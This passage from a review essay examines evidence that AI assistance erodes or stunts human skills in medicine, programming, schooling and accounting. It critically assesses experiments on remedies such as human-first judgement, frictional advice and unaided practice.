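Outside endoscopy, the evidence comes mostly from clinicians' accounts. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year studying software that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Their 42 participants included radiation oncologists, medical physicists, dosimetrists (who design the plans) and administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

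Planning became 15% faster, and participants reported more confidence. After a few months, however, some began saying things like "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that manual skills atrophied, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that experienced staff felt this happening. People can overestimate or underestimate their abilities, and researchers cannot tell from an interview whether a skill has faded or a specialist has merely stopped using it.

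### Programmers, students and accountants

Experiments outside medicine can assign people at random to work with or without AI, which makes the cause of a difference much clearer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a coding task that used an unfamiliar code library. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work.

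This is evidence of upskilling inhibition rather than deskilling, because the engineers had no prior knowledge of the library to lose. The experiment covered only one task, so it does not show whether the engineers who had the assistant would have caught up with more practice.

Studies of students have found similar effects. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better in mathematics practice than students without it, but worse on later work once the help was removed. It also describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people gave up sooner and did worse on mathematics and reading immediately after brief AI assistance. People are unlikely to lose the ability to read in one sitting, so this drop probably reflects effort or expectation. The same factors may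 have affected the Polish endoscopists on days when the software was off.

The clearest case of lost skill is still one studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which accountants struggled to work by hand once their firm's software was gone. According to Lenharo, the accountants had used this software, which was not AI, continuously for more than a decade. This is deskilling insofar as they once knew how to do the work by hand, but it is a case study of one firm, without test scores from before the software arrived. It shows that professionals can lose a skill after years of automation, but not how quickly the loss begins or how many of them it affects.

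## Proposed ways to preserve skill and how they have been tested

Researchers have proposed remedies for each step by which, in Cabitza's account, convenient advice leads to lost skill. They have mostly tested these remedies on students or small groups of clinicians, by counting right and wrong answers while the AI was available. None of the experiments by Cabitza's group described below tested people without AI weeks or months later, so the claim that these remedies preserve skill is still an inference.

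### Judging before seeing the advice

Under a human-first protocol, the physician judges every case before seeing the AI's advice, and so keeps practising. If the advice comes first, the physician can skip the unaided judgement. The human-first protocol should also weaken anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees.

In their 2025 review, Natali and colleagues recommend a version of this for radiology called double reading, in which the radiologist and the software interpret each image independently and their results are then compared. They cite earlier work by Cabitza's group as showing that double reading maintains diagnostic vigilance. However, a radiologist can be vigilant and still be out of practice. For breast cancer screening, Carter and colleagues (2020) similarly proposed adding AI to the existing human readers and revealing its output only after they have decided.

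The protocol preserves practice only if physicians take the first judgement seriously. Du-Crow's mammogram experiment, in which readers detected less when they expected AI support, suggests that they may not. A hurried physician could enter a guess and wait for the advice. A hospital might discourage this by recording the first judgements and showing physicians how often theirs were right.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, tested the order of advice in groups. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles, with three minutes for each. A simulated chatbot answered the first nine puzzles correctly, to build trust, and got six of the last ten wrong.

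Every student first had a minute to answer alone. Then 22 consulted the chatbot individually, and the others worked in groups of four. Some groups saw the chatbot's advice before discussing the puzzle, while others agreed on an answer before seeing it. The experiment therefore compares the two orders only in groups, not for a person working alone, which is the usual situation in a clinic.

| Arrangement | Final accuracy | Gain over the chatbot alone |
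|---|---|---|
| One student with the chatbot | 69.1% | 0.7 points (p = .76) |
| Group, advice before discussion | 78.9% | 10.5 points (p = .11) |
| Group, discussion before advice | 75.0% | 6.6 points (p = .30) |

None of the gains over the chatbot was statistically significant, and the number of groups was very small. The paper reports six groups, but its test statistics fit seven (three that saw the advice first and four that discussed first).

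Groups had significantly less automation bias than individuals. Average conservatism bias did not differ significantly, though it varied more among groups than among individuals. Groups that discussed first had less automation bias than groups that saw the advice first, but more conservatism bias, so discussing first seems to have made them less likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

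Natali and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that deliberation with peers is "the most powerful booster of human performance". In the groups that discussed first, discussion removed 16% of the errors, which raised accuracy from 50% to about 58%. The chatbot's advice then removed 41% of the remaining errors and raised accuracy to 75%. Before they saw the advice, these groups were also less accurate than single students with the chatbot. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a group is less likely than an individual to make a mistake by following the AI.

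### Why an explanation may not help

Other remedies change the advice itself. The most familiar is software that explains its answers, so that the physician can check the reasoning and perhaps learn from it. But an explanation that comes with an answer leaves the physician little to work out. A persuasive explanation can also lead people to accept wrong advice, which Cabitza's group calls the "white-box paradox."

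In *Explanations Considered Harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which people reject correct advice because its explanation is poor. Twenty-two master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them. Seven of the correct answers came with a good explanation, and the other six came with an explanation that agreed with the answer but was irrelevant to solving the puzzle.

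The students did significantly worse when a correct answer had an irrelevant explanation (p < .001). A random score from the condition with good explanations would be higher than one from the condition with irrelevant explanations about four times in five. The students were not significantly less confident, so they apparently did not notice the problem. The weakest students were affected most. Cabitza and his co-authors call this a halo effect, in which a poor explanation makes the advice seem poor too.

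Each puzzle had only one kind of explanation, so some of the difference may be due to harder puzzles. The design also closely matches that of the group experiment, including the 22 students working alone, and the two may share data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that explanations protect skill. Physicians already need the skill that an explanation is supposed to maintain in order to tell whether the explanation is relevant.

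An earlier experiment by the group had a more favourable result. In *Color Shadows 2* (2023), Natali, Famiglini and colleagues had 16 orthopaedic clinicians read 18 spinal X-rays without AI, then read them again three weeks later with an AI verdict and a coloured map of the regions that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 79% to 89%, although the AI alone was right only 77% of the time. The gain was significant among clinicians with more than five years' experience but not among the others. Because the verdict and the map appeared together, the study cannot show how much the map contributed. It also did not measure whether any skill lasted, because the clinicians had AI in the second session.

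### Advice that leaves work to do

Frictional AI is decision support designed to make the user stop and reason before accepting an answer. In 2019 Cabitza and colleagues described "programmed inefficiencies", such as a system that, instead of a diagnosis, gives clinicians partly conflicting clues to piece together. This is meant to prevent the first step in skill erosion by making it less convenient to accept advice without thinking.

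The idea resembles what the psychologist Robert Bjork calls "desirable difficulties", conditions that make learning harder at the time but improve memory later. Some difficulties don't improve memory. Designers made the typeface Sans Forgetica hard to read in the hope that readers would process the text more deeply, but Taylor and colleagues (2020) found that people did find it harder to read and remembered no more. Similarly, an extra click before a diagnosis may slow a physician down without making her think about the patient.

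The simplest kind of frictional AI sometimes abstains. Natali and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic tool could withhold its interpretation in certain cases until the clinician has made her own analysis. If the tool abstains only when it is unsure, clinicians get practice on ambiguous cases, but it still handles the routine ones, which are the cases pathologists fear losing touch with. To preserve routine skill, it would also have to abstain on some cases it could easily solve.

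A more radical design never recommends a diagnosis. In *Never tell me the odds* (2024), Cabitza, Natali and colleagues asked ten spine specialists and six residents to look for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays. After each physician recorded a diagnosis, the system displayed three similar past cases with known diagnoses. Two supported the physician's judgement and one contradicted it. The physician then made a final decision.

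Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the difference was not significant (p = .53). The physicians changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses. Eleven changes corrected an error and five introduced one, so errors fell from 61 to 55, or about one fewer for every 50 diagnoses. Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the residents did, although the residents rated the similar cases as more useful. A reported estimate that specialists avoided one error in every six diagnoses cannot be right as a count, because that would mean 30 errors avoided in their 180 diagnoses, and the whole group corrected only 11.

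The researchers think this design carries a low risk of over-reliance and deskilling because the physician still has to interpret the evidence. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group that received ordinary advice. The display may encourage physicians to keep their first answer, since two of the three cases it shows always agree with that answer.

Another experiment, *Let me think!* (2023), used similar cases to make clinicians doubt the AI. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues gave 16 orthopaedists the AI's verdict, followed by one similar case that the AI had classified correctly and one that it had got wrong. The orthopaedists changed about 4% of their decisions, more often for the worse. The more experienced orthopaedists made a disproportionate share of the harmful changes but also found the cases more useful, which suggests that physicians' opinions of a frictional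 tool are a poor guide to whether it helps them.

In the "judicial" protocol, the system presents opposing explanations for rival diagnoses instead of recommending one, and the clinician decides between them as a judge would. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which users became more confident, particularly about complex diagnoses (p = .034). Less experienced users benefited less, perhaps because weighing the arguments took too much mental effort. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the protocol may reduce automation bias and preserve clinicians' sense of agency. Greater confidence is weak evidence for either effect, because people can remain confident while doing worse, as the experiment on misleading explanations shows.

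In several of these experiments, the more experienced clinicians gained the most. This is encouraging for preventing deskilling but less so for preventing upskilling inhibition, because a trainee may not yet know enough to compare three X-rays or judge between two arguments.

The most direct evidence that the form of advice can improve unaided skill comes from outside Cabitza's group. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with 628 people in which the system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed. People who received these explanations became better at making decisions independently than people who received ordinary one-sided explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Unlike the judicial protocol, these explanations address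 a mistake the user is likely to make. Because the experiment compared two kinds of AI advice, it does not show that people learned more than they would have by practising alone. It also does not show whether experienced professionals would keep a skill through years of using such a system.

### Practice without the software

Even well-designed AI advice may not give clinicians enough practice. Natali and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals require clinicians to do regular reasoning exercises without AI, and that medical schools require students to diagnose cases unaided. These exercises would provide the missing practice and, if the results are recorded, would also reveal a decline in skill.

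The review cites aviation as a precedent. After evidence linked automation to a decline in pilots' manual flying and monitoring, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to make sure pilots regularly practise manual control. This shows that a safety-conscious industry took skill loss seriously, but the review gives no figures on whether the practice worked and relies on a single 2022 source for the policy.

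Preserving skill may also depend on what people practise. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that automation mainly weakens pilots' ability to diagnose failures. If so, hours of manual flying may train the less vulnerable skill. Similarly, doctors might benefit more from working through a whole case, starting with the patient's complaint, than from only searching a scan for nodules.

The colonoscopy studies offer some indirect evidence on whether regular work without AI preserves skill, because endoscopists in both Poland and Japan continued to do many procedures without the software. In Poland, detection fell even though nearly half of the procedures after the software's introduction were unaided. If lost skill caused the fall, this mix of aided and unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists showed no such decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work,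 so a hospital can't use them to determine how much is enough.

Working without the software raises an ethical problem if the software helps patients. Panesar and colleagues, writing about neurosurgery, suggest that emphasizing manual skill might reduce deskilling, but they doubt that surgeons could maintain that emphasis given their duty to provide the best available treatment. Radiologists can avoid much of this problem by practising on old scans with known diagnoses, but endoscopists cannot use old recordings to practise handling the instrument.

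Simulation may help preserve skills. De Andres Crespo and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence that trainees' technical skills decline markedly when they get less hands-on practice, and virtual reality is one recommended way to replace that practice. Flight simulators similarly let pilots practice for emergencies they rarely meet. However, simulators do not fully reproduce surprise, and a pilot who knows that a session will test engine failure will be watching for it. A physician in an exercise about faulty AI advice would likewise be watching for errors, unless most of the advice were correct.

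Trainees need to work on real cases as well as exercises. A hospital could reserve some patients or scans, including routine ones, for trainees to assess under supervision without the software, and let them use it more freely as they improve. This is a remedy for upskilling inhibition, but the hospital would lose some of the time the software saves.

AI tutors could provide more practice without taking up as much of a senior physician's time. A tutor might set a case, wait for the trainee's diagnosis and then question the reasoning. Natali and colleagues regard the value of such systems as an open question and call for studies of whether they improve clinicians' proficiency over time. High-school students in Bastani's experiment did worse after unrestricted AI help, which suggests that a tutor can weaken skills if it gives answers too readily.

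Plans for outages limit the harm when the software stops, but they do not prevent skill loss. A hospital can keep a manual way of doing each task, train staff to cover for one another and rehearse a day without the system. The accounting firm whose staff struggled after it stopped using its software might have discovered the problem sooner through such a rehearsal.

### What friction costs

The most obvious drawback is the extra time required. Bach and colleagues (2023) asked ophthalmologists about recording a decision before seeing AI advice and about writing down their reasons. Writing down reasons helped them organize their thoughts, but they had serious concerns about efficiency. Hospitals often buy software to save time, so a protocol that uses up the time saved is likely to be the first thing staff abandon on a busy day. In anaesthesia, where some decisions take seconds, even a short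 delay could be dangerous.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people either wait 30 seconds for AI advice or request it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but users gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably not the people most likely to accept advice without thought.

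Offering several diagnoses does not necessarily irritate users. In an unpublished study by Rubegni, Natali and colleagues (2025), 11 Swiss radiologists tried one prototype that gave a single diagnosis and another that gave three or four, with evidence for each. They rated the two about equally easy to use and tended to prefer the one with several diagnoses. However, they viewed still images in a research session, without a queue of patients.

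The most serious drawback is that people made wary of wrong advice may also reject correct advice. Jong and colleagues (2025) found this with partial explanations, which point out an error without supplying the correction. The groups that discussed puzzles before seeing advice showed the same tendency, as did the clinicians in the four human-first experiments that Campagner and colleagues analysed. Those experiments had no advice-first comparison, so it is unknown how much of the clinicians' tendency the protocol caused.

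Suppose a human-first protocol leads a radiology department to reject correct advice on 20 more scans a year, and the software is wrong on 500. If all mistakes are equally serious, the protocol must help radiologists catch at least 20 more of those 500 errors, or 4%, to make up for the loss. Some of that benefit might come immediately from less automation bias. The part that comes from preserved skill would appear only later, as radiologists without the protocol got worse. Existing experiments give a rough idea of how often clinicians reject correct advice, but no estimate of how much skill a protocol preserves.
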